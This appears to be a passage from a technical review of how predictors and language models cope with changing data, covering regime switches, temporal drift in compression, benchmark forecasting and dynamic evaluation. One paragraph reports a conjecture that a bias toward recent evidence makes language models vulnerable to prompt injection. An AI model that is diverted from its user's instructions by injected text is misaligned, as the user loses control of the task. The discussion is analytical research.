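Even a network that has learned its training distribution perfectly uses extra bits when the test data follow a different distribution. The average excess is the divergence between the new mixture of sources and the old one. For example, the ideal predictor for sources that change every 20 symbols restarts its counts only at those scheduled changes. If a 20-symbol segment instead contains ten ones followed by ten zeros, this predictor uses 22.5 bits, while a KT estimator restarted at the actual change would use 5.

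Genewein and colleagues trained networks on data generated under the assumptions of PTW or of Willems's method, then tested them on sequences with uniformly random segment lengths. The networks trained on Willems's assumptions still performed almost exactly like his algorithm, so they had acquired its weaknesses too. Those trained on PTW data did slightly better on the new sequences than PTW itself, but the better a network had matched PTW on the original data, the less robust it was. Networks that matched PTW more closely had also acquired its strong bias toward changes at halves and quarters of the sequence, which doesn't fit uniformly random segment lengths.

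Foucault and colleagues similarly found that networks trained on more changeable data revised their forecasts more during testing, as the optimal predictor for such data does.

Networks trained on PTW sequences of 256 symbols also fell further behind PTW as the test sequences grew longer, up to 4,096 symbols, though none failed completely. The two kinds of LSTM fell behind least. In an example with 512 symbols and no change, the plain LSTM lost most around positions 128 and 384. Position 128 is the middle of a training sequence, where half of the training data had a change. In a PTW sequence of 512 symbols, the most likely change point is after symbol 256, where the training sequences ended. When a change occurred there, the networks had given it a lower probability than PTW had. The transformer seemed to have a further problem, since its forecasts in the example without a change became worse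 from position 256 onwards.

Part of the decline therefore comes from the altered distribution of change points and part from the networks themselves. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (December 2025) reports results for a transformer with 2.7 million parameters trained on 20-step sequences from hidden Markov models, which switch between hidden states with the same probabilities at every position. Within 20 steps, the entropy of the transformer's output differed from that of exact inference by 0.000075 bits on average. The difference rose smoothly to 0.0125 bits at 30 steps and 0.029 bits at 50. Because the rule for switching stayed the same, this small increase in error came from greater length alone.

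Genewein and colleagues also suggest a link to prompt injection, in which text placed in a language model's input diverts the model from its user's instructions. A predictor built for switching sources should weight recent evidence of a new regime heavily, and they consider it plausible that this makes language models vulnerable to such text. This is a conjecture, since their networks read only zeros and ones. They also hope that the results extend to segments more complex than coin tosses, but they call this speculative. No exact Bayesian predictor is available for comparison on real data. Changes can be easier to detect in rich data, though. Telling two similar coins apart may take many tosses, whereas a single frame of a video game often identifies the game.

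### Training without switches

A network's behavior after a change is much less predictable if its training sequences never contained one. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on lists of example pairs (x, y), where x has two coordinates. Within a list, y was either a linear function of x or a weighted sum of its squared coordinates, with new random weights for each list. The networks had to predict y for a further x. For this kind of data, researchers usually replace log loss with squared error. The target is much the same, because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the Bayesian average of the possible answers.

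No training list mixed linear and quadratic functions. In the tests, up to 20 linear examples came before up to 20 quadratic ones, and the final question was quadratic. Without any linear examples, the error was close to zero after more than two quadratic ones, as expected with two unknown weights. Each added linear example tended to raise the error. Further quadratic examples lowered it again, but each one helped less, especially when many linear examples had come first.

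The Bayesian argument explains why there was no reason to expect a clean recovery. The training examples contained no noise, so a list that switches from a linear function to a quadratic one had probability zero under the training distribution. The training loss never measured the network's response to such a list, so a perfectly trained network could respond in any way.

The order of training also mattered. Networks that saw only linear lists in the first half of training and only quadratic ones in the second recovered fastest when a list switched from linear to quadratic, while networks that saw both kinds in random order recovered least. But the sequentially trained networks did much worse when the switch went from quadratic to linear, which Rød and colleagues attribute to forgetting of the earlier task. Their quick recovery in the other direction may reflect a strong bias towards quadratic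 functions rather than a general ability to handle change.

The variety of sources in training also matters. At one extreme, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) examines a small transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model. The network does not need to infer the source from its context, because its parameters can store the source's probabilities. Its attention layer collected the most recent symbols, and its output layer almost exactly matched the best linear predictor for a window of eight symbols. The network reacts to switches between hidden states, but its training does not reward the ability to learn a new source.

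*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trains transformers on different numbers of Markov chains, sources in which the next state depends on the current one. Four Bayesian predictors describe the transformers' behaviour well across the training sets. They differ in their prior and in whether they infer the chain from how often each state occurs or from how often each state follows another. Two of them give weight only to the chains in the training set, so, like fixed share with a closed list of experts, they have no good forecast for a regime outside the list.

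### How a transformer can weigh possible change points

Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*, studied transformers on regression data with a change inside the sequence. They first show how a transformer could do the necessary computation. In their model, y is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus noise, and the weights change once, after an unknown pair k. The best prediction is

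ŷ = Σ α_k m_k,

where m_k is the prediction from the pairs after k alone and α_k is the probability, given the data so far, that the change came at k.

Four layers are enough. In the first layer, attention averages certain products of the x and y values over all pairs so far, and multiplying by the number of pairs turns each average into a running total, or prefix sum. In the second layer, a separate attention head for each candidate k fetches the prefix sum at k, and the network subtracts it from the latest total to get the sum over only the pairs after k. With coin tosses, the total would be the number of ones. If there were 2 ones in the first 10 tosses and 11 in the first 20, then 9 of the last 10 were ones. The last two layers turn these differences into a prediction and a weight for each candidate, and take the weighted average of the predictions.

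The number of attention heads grows with the number of candidate change points. A transformer with no information about the change point needs about t heads at step t, just as Willems's method needs t estimators. If the change is known to lie between pairs 10 and 20, 11 candidates are enough, and if the exact change point is known, one is enough. By the theorem, some transformer of this form comes as close as desired to the best prediction on all bounded inputs.

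The proof has a gap. Its formula for the weights omits the probability of the pairs before each candidate change point. This term does not cancel, contrary to the proof, because a later candidate leaves more pairs before the change. The construction can be repaired, since the prefix sum at k contains what the missing term requires. The theorem covers a single change between linear functions and establishes only that suitable parameters exist. Experiments are needed to test whether training finds them.

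In the main experiment, each sequence had 30 pairs. The change came after a random pair between 10 and 20 during training and always after pair 12 in the 5,000 test sequences. Dudley and colleagues used the network's position signals to provide different amounts of information about the change point. When the transformer received the exact position in advance, it closely matched a regression that uses only data from the current regime. When it received only the range, it closely followed the exact Bayesian average over candidate change points.

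A network given no signal about when the change would occur performed like the one given the range, because every training sequence changed within that range. At the change, both networks' errors rose to nearly ten times those of a predictor with no data, and the networks needed several more pairs to recover. Before the change, they did slightly worse than the network with advance notice, because they had to allow for the possibility that the change had already happened. A second experiment, on sequences of 40 states from a linear dynamical system, showed the same pattern.

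All the test changes fell within the range used in training. The ideal predictor for that training data assigns zero probability to a change after pair 25 or to a second change, so these results are not evidence that the networks would predict well after either.

In another variant, the new weights were roughly the old weights with their signs reversed, so the old pairs still held information about the new regime. The transformer used them to predict the new regime, closely matching a Bayesian method that knows the relation. Such networks can therefore learn more than when to discard old data. The four-layer construction doesn't include this ability. If the new regime were unrelated to the old one, using the old pairs this way would presumably produce confident errors just after the change.

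### When the date of the change is known

Dudley and colleagues then tested TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables of data, on real data. They gave it the dates of possible changes, so they did not test whether it could detect changes unaided.

One test used records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021, cut into episodes of 30 time steps around known policy changes. The model received other episodes as examples and forecast three steps ahead. Adding a column that encoded each step's distance from the policy change reduced the average error by about 25% for forecasts made just before the change. The advantage faded as data from the new regime accumulated. All versions of the input table also included whether to expect a rise or a fall, which a forecaster may not know in practice.

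The other test predicted the next day's value of the US federal funds rate and of the S&P 500 share index. The extra column gave the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement by the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. Adding this column lowered the average error for both series. The task is described as volatility forecasting in the paper's summary, although the targets were the values themselves.

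In lossless coding, an encoder and decoder that both know when changes are likely would avoid most of the bits otherwise needed to encode the positions of the changes, but they would still have to learn each new regime.

### Gradual drift

Not every source has change points to find. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed regression in which the weights w drift a little at each step,

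w_i = γ w_(i−1) + random noise,

with γ between 0 and 1. They studied gated linear attention, a simplified form of attention that compresses the past into a running summary S. With each new example it updates

S ← λS + contribution of the new example.

At λ = 1 this is ordinary linear attention, in which the oldest example counts as much as the latest. A smaller λ discounts old examples, just as an adaptive coder discounts old counts, and gives a memory of about 1/(1 − λ) examples.

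They prove that training the remaining parameters leads to the lowest achievable error for a given λ, and derive that error. In approximations for inputs with many coordinates, the best λ is at or near γ when prompts are very long or when drift noise is small compared with the initial weights. For γ = 0.95, that means a memory of about 20 examples. In general, the best λ also depends on the noise and the inputs. Experiments with 100 examples per prompt confirmed that the best λ was below 1 under noticeable drift.

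The paper describes this as a learnable bias towards recent data, but in the analysis λ is a single fixed number, and the researchers compare different values of it. The theory doesn't cover the original form of gated linear attention, which computes a separate factor for every token and could in principle shorten the memory just after an abrupt change. In the experiments, models with several layers also had lower errors than models with one, which Qin and colleagues attribute to memories of different lengths.

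The comparison between the attention model and two classical adaptive filters is not very informative. The filters' average squared errors were both about 0.26 at γ = 0.8, and were 1.01 and 0.89 at γ = 0.95. If the inputs have unit variance, always predicting zero would give errors of 0.28 at γ = 0.8 and 1.03 at γ = 0.95, so the filters barely improved on a constant forecast. This is probably because each filter ran at one setting for every rate of drift, while the attention model could use a range of λ values.

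Qin and colleagues also put both kinds of attention into GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it to classify sentences by sentiment from 20 examples. The version with λ = 0.9 was more accurate than the one without discounting. But the task stayed the same throughout each prompt, so drift cannot explain the advantage.

### Choosing actions while rewards change

Related work concerns decisions in bandit problems, where a player repeatedly chooses one of several actions and sees only the reward of the chosen one. Dynamic regret is the total reward missed compared with taking the best action in each round, so it is measured in reward instead of bits. A player who doesn't notice a change can lose a fixed amount of reward in every later round.

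Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can keep dynamic regret over T rounds to the order of

min{√(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T},

apart from logarithmic factors. J is the number of stretches with constant rewards, and Δ is the total amount by which rewards change. With four stretches in 10,000 rounds, the first expression is 200, or 0.02 per round. This is the best possible order.

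The proof shows that a transformer can imitate an existing algorithm called MASTER, which runs copies of a simpler method over time windows of many different lengths and restarts when statistical tests indicate a change. The guarantee assumes that a transformer can also imitate the simpler method. It also requires on the order of T³ log T training records, where T is the number of rounds, and the construction has a layer whose width grows as T⁴ log T. For 200 rounds, ignoring constants, the width is about ten billion. The theorem therefore gives little information about the transformers in the experiments, which had 16 layers and trained on 100,000 records for each setting.

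In the harder setting, Chen and colleagues multiplied all rewards by a wave that alternated between positive and negative values, so that the best action regularly became the worst. The training waves had periods of 200, 100, 67 and 50 rounds. On a new wave with a period of 56 rounds, within the training range, the transformer matched or beat the specialised algorithms, including versions with MASTER. With a period of 40 rounds, faster than anything in training, it no longer outperformed them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rapidly changing examples in the training data.

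## Frozen language models on newer text and unfamiliar data

A language model learns from text up to its training cutoff and then, with its parameters frozen, predicts text written months or years later. The true distribution of the newer text is unknown, so researchers compare the model's log loss on it with the model's loss on older text, with the loss of a model trained on more recent data, or with the compressed size from a program such as gzip, which needs no training. The same model can look quite different depending on the comparison.

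### Loss and distance from the training period

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, trained two versions of a transformer with 287 million parameters, one only on text up to September 2017 and a control on an equal amount of text that ran to the end of 2019 but excluded the test documents. Both then predicted the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. The researchers ran this experiment on two news collections and on abstracts from arXiv, an online repository of scientific papers.

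They reported perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average log loss in bits per word. A model with a perplexity of 20 needs, on average, as many bits per word as it takes to identify one of 20 equally likely words.

| Test text, 2018–2019 | Perplexity of control | Perplexity of model trained to 2017 | Extra bits per word | Share of control's training text from 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
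| News, smaller collection | 21.1 | 22.5 | 0.09 | 6% |
| News, larger collection | 18.4 | 21.3 | 0.21 | 35% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.4 | 23.1 | 0.11 | 15% |

The drop in performance looks larger in perplexity than in bits. On the larger news collection, perplexity rose by 16% but code length by only 5%. The gap between the frozen model and the control also depends on how much recent text the control had, and it was widest where the control had the most.

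On all three collections, the older model fell further behind the control as the test months got further from 2017. The two models had to be compared month by month because raw loss also depends on the test documents. For example, perplexity was higher in months with longer documents.

The older model's disadvantage grew fastest on proper nouns and numbers, and faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were common in the test text but rare or absent in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model needed an average of 6.8 bits for each of these words, compared with 4.5 bits across all words.

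In-context adaptation recovered part of this loss. One of these words took 9.4 bits to encode the first time it appeared in a document. The second time, it took 6.2 bits if the first occurrence was still in the model's context and 11.4 bits if it was not. This 5-bit difference may overstate the benefit of context, since words that recur only after a long gap may be harder to predict anyway. In a separate test, models answered questions about 2009 news articles with the article in context. A model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well as one trained on a further year.

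Increasing the model's size to 448 million parameters lowered perplexity by 5.5%, but perplexity still rose over time at about the same rate. By late 2019, the smaller control model predicted both news collections better than the larger model, whose training text ended in 2017.

### Eighty-three months of text

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, measured code lengths directly. They used 14 models to compress text from every month between January 2017 and November 2023, in separate chunks of 2,048 tokens. The text came from successive versions of 500 Wikipedia articles, BBC front-page news, 75 software projects and arXiv papers. Because many developers had not published exact training cutoffs, the researchers treated 2023 as the test period for every model.

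LLaMA-65B, a 65-billion-parameter model that Meta released in February 2023, had the largest drop in performance. Most of its training text came from web crawls between 2017 and 2020. The table gives compression rates, including gzip's as a rough check on whether the text itself became harder to compress.

| Text | LLaMA-65B, 2017–2022 | LLaMA-65B, 2023 | gzip, 2017–2022 | gzip, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
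| Wikipedia | 3.57% | 4.67% | 37.8% | 37.7% |
| BBC news | 7.24% | 7.99% | 36.5% | 37.3% |
| Code | 3.30% | 3.76% | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| arXiv papers | 8.39% | 8.38% | 33.1% | 33.0% |

On Wikipedia, LLaMA-65B needed 31% more bits for text from 2023 than for earlier text, according to the figures in the paper's table, although the paper's text gives 20%. On news, it needed 10% more. A small part of that increase may be due to the newer articles being harder to compress, since gzip's output also grew by 2%. On code, gzip compressed the newer text better than the older text, but LLaMA-65B compressed it worse.

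The LLaMA model family and its successor, Llama 2, compressed BBC news about equally well until early 2020. LLaMA's results then worsened, while Llama 2's stayed steady until its own cutoff in September 2022 and declined sharply afterwards. This difference links the decline to the training data. On Wikipedia, results declined more gradually after each cutoff.

All 14 models compressed the arXiv papers from 2023 slightly better than earlier ones, which Li and colleagues tentatively attribute to a consistent academic style. This need not conflict with the loss on abstracts in the 2021 study. Those abstracts averaged only 172 words, whereas a chunk of a full paper gives a model more context for learning the paper's vocabulary. The 2021 study also used a control model, which can reveal a loss even when the new text is easier to predict.

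### Lost recall or a changed source

A rise in compressed size at the training cutoff can reflect lost recall as well as any real change in the source. Even if a newspaper's source were perfectly stationary, a model that had memorised the paper's archive would compress new articles worse than archived ones, because it could recall only the archived sentences.

Recall of training text can greatly improve compression. In *Llamazip*, Dréano, Molloy and Murphy (2025) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to compress *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 2.5% of its size and *Frankenstein* to 3.7%. A novel and two academic books published after the model's release compressed to 25–27%, while gzip compressed all five texts to 35–38%. Llamazip stores only the tokens that the model fails to guess, so it compresses new text much less well than arithmetic coding does. In *Investigating the Fundamental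 Limit*, Armstrong, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic coding with a Llama 3 model of the same size and needed 0.39 bits per character for *Alice* and 0.75 for news from December 2025. Famous novels are an extreme case because the web contains so many copies of them.

The results of Li and colleagues also suggest that LLaMA memorised Wikipedia text. For 2017–2022, the compression rate of the 65-billion-parameter version is 52% lower than that of the 7-billion-parameter version on Wikipedia, but only 11% lower on news and 10% lower on arXiv papers. A general improvement in prediction would probably be more even across the three sources. The rate on Wikipedia also rose more in 2023 the larger the version was, by 4% for the 7-billion version, 9% for the 13-billion version and 31% for the 65-billion version.

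The Wikipedia test follows the same 500 articles, whose average length grew only from 55,000 to 61,000 characters between 2017 and 2023, so much of the 2023 text was probably old. If three quarters of it still compressed to 3.6%, and the new or rewritten quarter compressed to 8%, roughly the rate for news, the average would be 4.7%. This is almost exactly the observed figure, so the new text could explain the result without any change in how people write Wikipedia articles.

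The comparison with Llama 2 has the same weakness, since Llama 2 may have memorised articles from 2021 and 2022 that were not in LLaMA's training data. The 2021 study largely avoids this problem because neither of its models was trained on the test documents.

### One model for every year

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, extended the controlled approach to a whole decade. They used three collections of filtered web pages from the public archive Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (2013–2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013–2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013–2024). For each year of each collection, they trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on 8.2 billion tokens. They tested the resulting 35 models on text from the other years of the same collection.

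Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

For example, if text from 2020 took 3.05 nats per token under the 2015 model and 3.00 under the 2020 model, the excess loss would be 0.05. The subtraction removes differences in difficulty between test years, which matter because web text has become easier to compress. Between 2013 and the end of each collection, documents grew longer and general-purpose compressors reduced them to a smaller share of their original size. A frozen model's raw loss could therefore be lower on newer pages even as its training data became less suitable for them.

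If each model perfectly described the text of its year, the excess loss would be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two years' text distributions. Real models are imperfect, but those within each collection have the same size and amount of training, so they differ mainly in training year.

In all three collections, the excess loss grew smoothly with the gap between the training year and the test year. It was also larger when a model was tested on text newer than its training data, as happens when people use language models, than when the text was older.

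The asymmetry probably arises because the dates in these collections record when Common Crawl fetched a page, not when it was written. A crawl from 2020 can include pages from 2013 that are still online, but a crawl from 2013 can't include anything written in 2020. A model trained on the later crawl has therefore seen both old and new vocabulary. Pages that stay online for several years may also make neighbouring crawls more alike than the writing from those years was.

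Each of these models learned from a single year of text, but developers usually train on many years. Thomas and colleagues therefore also compared models trained on all FineWeb text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually had lower perplexity on the following year's web pages and on biomedical abstracts. They had no clear advantage on arXiv text, which is consistent with the earlier study, where compression of arXiv papers stayed stable.

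### Changes in how the text is collected

In all three collections, the mix of topics and the mix of parts of speech moved steadily away from those of 2013. The researchers also used an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged these lists for each year. By the end of the period, the average within one collection had moved about as far as the 2013 distance between DCLM and Nemotron, which were filtered differently.

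The sharpest shift in topics came in 2017, when the number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb and tripled in the other two collections. Common Crawl had expanded its coverage that year by adding pages within two links of the million most popular domains. Much of the 2017 shift may therefore reflect this wider coverage rather than a change in how people were writing.

Text written by language models is a more recent influence. An automatic detector estimated that its share of FineWeb and Nemotron was flat until ChatGPT was released in November 2022, then rose sharply. The frequency of words associated with chatbots, such as "delve", followed the same pattern. The other trends began years earlier, so machine-written text can't be their main cause, though it may have accelerated them.

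### Scores that depend on the date

Besides code length, a model can be judged by its accuracy on practical tasks, which can rise or fall on newer text. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Sol and Luna, without web access or other tools. In one task, the models had to match missing citations in scientific papers from 2012 to 2025 with the right works from a list. Both versions did worse on newer papers. In the other task, they answered questions from memory about news from 2007 to 2020, and both did better on newer articles.

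GPT-5.6 came out in 2026, so the news results do not involve a training cutoff. They may have improved because the web contains more coverage of recent events. The decline on citations may also have causes other than outdated knowledge. For instance, if newer papers cite more works, the models have longer lists to choose from.

Pooling questions from many years into one benchmark score hides such trends. To measure the consequences, the researchers used 19 configurations of openly available models and 12 sets of dated tasks. They forecast each score for the next year or month using only earlier scores. The table shows the average error in percentage points for five of the seven methods they tried.

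| Forecast of the next score | Error, yearly | Error, monthly |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.08 | 2.16 |
| Latest score | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.94 | 1.34 |

For yearly scores, using the latest score as the forecast gave an error 35% lower than using the average of all earlier scores. The average gives the oldest score as much weight as the newest, as the KT estimator does with symbols. Monthly scores are noisier because they come from fewer questions, so a forecast based on several recent months did better than one based on the latest month alone. The best memory length for probability smoothing depends on the same tradeoff between noise and delay.

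Recent scores had an even larger advantage on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems from 2023 to 2025. The latest monthly score had an error of 8.5 points, compared with 15.5 for the average of earlier months. The advantage remained clear when the researchers used only problems published after each model's cutoff, so the cutoff alone does not explain it.

Old scores can also lead to the wrong choice of model. When models classified arXiv papers by subject, the pooled average ranked Llama-3.1-70B first in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on was best in 10 of them. More accurate forecasts don't always improve the choice. The latest monthly score predicted performance better than the pooled average but picked the best model less often. Most of its gain came from reducing errors that were the same for every model, which doesn't affect the ranking.

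### Newer models on text from July 2026

If the age of the training data were the main influence on compression, newer models would usually compress new text better. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) makes it possible to check this by calculating ideal code lengths for 80 models on text from July 2026, with 500 samples in each of 14 categories. Dividing these lengths by the size of the original text in bytes allows a fair comparison between models that tokenize text differently.

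The table compares three models of moderate size. The cutoff for Llama 2 comes from Li and colleagues, and the one for Llama 3.1 from van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

| Model | Training cutoff | News | English fiction | Mathematics papers | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | September 2022 | 7.99% | 9.85% | 7.07% | 5.62% |
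| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 8.01% | 9.89% | 6.36% | 5.08% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | unknown; released February 2026 | 8.60% | 10.15% | 6.06% | 4.51% |

On news, Qwen3.5-9B needed 7% more bits than Llama-3.1-8B, although it came out more than two years after Llama-3.1-8B's training cutoff. Llama-2-13B, whose training data ended almost four years before the test, did as well as Llama-3.1-8B. It is the largest of the three, but size doesn't explain the difference between the other two. Tan and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of all 80 models. For models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, it gives a compression rate of about 8.4% on news, so Llama-3.1-8B did better than its size would suggest and Qwen3.5-9B slightly worse.

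The ranking reverses on technical text. Qwen3.5-9B needed 5% fewer bits than Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics papers and 11% fewer on Python code. Across successive Qwen models of similar size, the compression rate on Python fell from 4.96% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 4.74% (Qwen3-8B) to 4.51% (Qwen3.5-9B), while on news it stayed at about 8.6%. Thomas and colleagues note that the developers of Qwen3 increased the share of science and reasoning data in the later stages of training. The kind of text a model learned from can evidently matter more than a few years' difference in age.

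The comparison does not isolate the effect of age, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training mix. It also doesn't show whether Qwen3.5-9B learned from much news written after 2023. The model's later release date makes a later cutoff very likely, but its losses can't establish the cutoff date. Van Adrichem and colleagues checked a method that estimates a model's cutoff from its perplexity on dated text. Across 13 models, the estimates were wrong by 2.7 years on average. The estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was May 2019, more than four years too early.

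Their own method estimates the cutoff by having a model continue phrases such as "In 2022 there" and taking the first year for which "is" or "will" is more likely than "was". These estimates were off by only 10 months on average, so the association between years and verb tenses seems to follow the cutoff more closely than overall loss does.

### The loss beside the advantage over gzip

If the decoder already has the model's parameters, the extra bits needed for newer text are few compared with the bits a language model saves. In Li and colleagues' data, the smallest LLaMA model compressed BBC news from before 2023 to 8.1% of its original size and news from 2023 to 8.5%, while gzip compressed the 2023 news to 37.3%. The increase of 0.4 percentage points offset little more than 1% of the model's advantage over gzip. LLaMA-65B worsened more, but the increase still offset only 2.5% of its advantage.

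In a later test, Armstrong and colleagues used Llama 3 to compress news from December 2025 to 9.3% of its original size. The newer general-purpose compressor zstd, at a high setting, compressed it to 32%. The sample was only three CNN articles, totaling 14,547 bytes. A file this short puts zstd at a disadvantage, because zstd has to learn the vocabulary from the file itself. However, the gap is close to the one on BBC news, where the sample contained about 6 million bytes a month.

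These losses are small compared with the loss in the two-coin file, where a code that kept using the first coin's probabilities needed 3.7 times as many bits as necessary. The switch to the second coin reversed the probabilities the code was using. News from a later year contains new names and events, but spelling, grammar and most common words stay the same, and the model can pick up some of the new names from its context.

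The amount of context can affect compression as much as the age of the text. On Wikipedia text from 2023, Llama-2-7B's compression rate fell from 7.54% to 7.28% when nearly every prediction had at least 1,536 preceding tokens, instead of each chunk starting with an empty context. That 0.26-point drop is slightly larger than the 0.22 points the rate had risen since the earlier years. Continued training on newer text can also reduce the loss.

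### Images and sound

The shift is much larger when a model trained mostly on text has to predict the bytes of an image or a sound recording. Two studies tried this with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and got opposite results.

Delétang and colleagues cut greyscale images into patches of 32 by 64 pixels, so that each patch filled one chunk of 2,048 bytes, and did the same with stretches of recorded speech. Llama 2 compressed the images to 53.4% of their size and the speech to 23.1%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5% on the images, and FLAC, which is designed for sound, reached 30.3% on the speech. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, did better still, with 48.0% and 21.0% according to the paper's results table. (The abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%.)

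In the study by Li and colleagues, Llama 2 expanded images from BBC news to 182% of their original size and audio from BBC radio and podcasts to 163%. The other 12 models they tried on this material also made it larger.

| Data | Llama-2-7B | gzip | PNG for images, FLAC for sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Delétang and colleagues | 53% | 71% | 59% |
| Images, Li and colleagues | 182% | 65% | 65% |
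| Sound, Delétang and colleagues | 23% | 36% | 30% |
| Sound, Li and colleagues | 163% | 86% | 76% |

Harder data may explain part of the difference for sound. Gzip reduced the speech recordings to 36% of their original size but the BBC audio only to 86%, so the BBC audio had far fewer simple patterns. Harder data doesn't explain the difference for images, because gzip compressed the BBC images slightly better than the others. Context length was also similar, at about 2,000 bytes or tokens per chunk.

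The most likely cause is how the bytes were presented to the model. Li and colleagues gave each byte its own reserved token. Llama's vocabulary includes 256 such tokens as a fallback for characters it otherwise lacks, so they are rare in ordinary text, and long runs of them are rarer still. The model therefore had few examples from which to learn how one byte token relates to another. Delétang and colleagues converted the bytes before tokenising them, which probably produced input closer to the characters in the model's training data. Running both methods on the same images would test this explanation.

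Familiar input alone is not enough for a model to compress images. The small network that Delétang and colleagues trained only on the bytes of Wikipedia text expanded the images to 216% of their original size, much as it had expanded speech. Llama 2 and Chinchilla were trained on far more varied text. A model predicts such text better if it can work out from the context what kind of sequence it is processing.

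An expansion to 182% means the model used an average of 14.6 bits for each 8-bit byte. A predictor that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would have used exactly 8, so the language model must often have given very low probability to the byte that came next. Averaging the two predictors' probabilities for the whole stream would have limited the code length to 1 bit more than the original size.

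## Experiments that update a language model after training

When a source changes, a frozen model's parameters no longer match it, and the model's context makes up for only part of the mismatch. Researchers have tried updating the parameters with small gradient steps on a document as the model processes it, and resuming training every month or every few years on newly collected text.

### Scoring before learning

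Dynamic evaluation, which Mikolov and colleagues pioneered around 2010, processes a text in chunks.

1. The model predicts the next chunk, perhaps 128 tokens, with its current parameters, and the log loss goes into the running total.
2. The program computes the gradient of that loss and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it.
3. The model goes on to the next chunk with the new parameters.
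4. At the end of a document, the program either keeps the parameters or restores the original ones.

Ben Krause and colleagues developed the method in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) and applied it to Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a memory of earlier segments, in *Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (2019). On Wikipedia articles, it lowered perplexity from 18.3 to 16.4, or by 0.16 bits per word, according to Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*

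Scoring each chunk before learning from it makes the total a valid code length, because the parameters that predict a chunk depend only on earlier chunks, which the decoder already has. If the model learned from each chunk before scoring it, the total would no longer be a valid code length. For example, a KT estimator that counted the first symbol before predicting it would give that symbol probability 3/4, whether it was a zero or a one. The probabilities of the two symbols would sum to 1.5, which is more than 1, so no decodable code could have the corresponding lengths.

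Researchers often try several learning rates on the test text itself and report the best result. A decoder could not know the best rate in advance, but specifying one of four rates adds only 2 bits, which hardly affects the result for a long text.

Lazaridou and colleagues found that updating a model trained on text up to 2017 helped only slightly overall on news from 2018 and 2019. It reduced the code length by 0.018 bits per word, a fifth of the gap between this model and a control model trained on newer data. The code length of emerging words such as "Novichok" fell much more, from 6.8 bits to 6.0. Even the first appearance of such a word in an article took 8.5 bits instead of 9.4. The frozen model had the same context, so the difference must come from what the updated model's parameters retained of earlier text.

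### One hundred books

*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a much longer sequence. The researchers trained transformers with 150 million to 1 billion parameters on web pages, then on books published before 1919. The test sequence consisted of 100 other books from the same collection, joined into 11.8 million tokens in all. By default, they updated the model with one gradient step every 128 tokens.

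| Procedure | Nats per token | Total, millions of nats | Ideal size, millions of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 2.26 | 26.73 | 4.82 |
| Updated throughout | 2.23 | 26.38 | 4.76 |
| Updated, with a reset at each new book | 2.20 | 26.20 | 4.72 |

The last total works out to 2.21 or 2.22 nats per token, so the published average of 2.20 seems slightly too low. Based on the totals, updating saved 1.3% without resets and 2.0% with them.

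Resetting worked better because a model that had just finished one book had specialised in that book. At the start of the next one it often predicted worse than the frozen model, and it usually needed thousands of tokens to gain a clear advantage. A reset discards that specialisation but keeps what the model has learned about old books in general. A reset KT estimator, by contrast, starts again from a probability of 1/2.

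The program was given the starting point of each book. Encoding the 99 boundaries would take about 1,800 bits, while the resets saved about 260,000 bits compared with continuous updating, so resetting would still save space if the boundaries had to be encoded. A single stream of news or messages has no such markers, and Rannen-Triki and colleagues leave detecting good reset points automatically to future work.

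They also varied whether the model had trained on 0, 1,000 or 10,000 books before the test. Updating helped most when it had trained on none. A model trained only on web pages has to learn the spelling, vocabulary and punctuation of old books during the test, as well as the features of each book. Earlier training on books teaches it what they have in common. As the number of training books increased, the gain from updating shrank, then levelled off without disappearing, presumably because each book still has its own names and style.

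The results in the table come from models already trained on books. For a model trained only on web pages, resetting at every boundary would also discard what it had learned that applies across books, so resetting might help less or even do harm.

Among models that had not trained on books, a context of 512 tokens gave lower loss than one of 2,048 for the same amount of computation. After enough training on books, the longer context gave lower loss. Gradient steps therefore help most when the model's earlier training data differs greatly from the data it must predict.

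### Attention that already adapts

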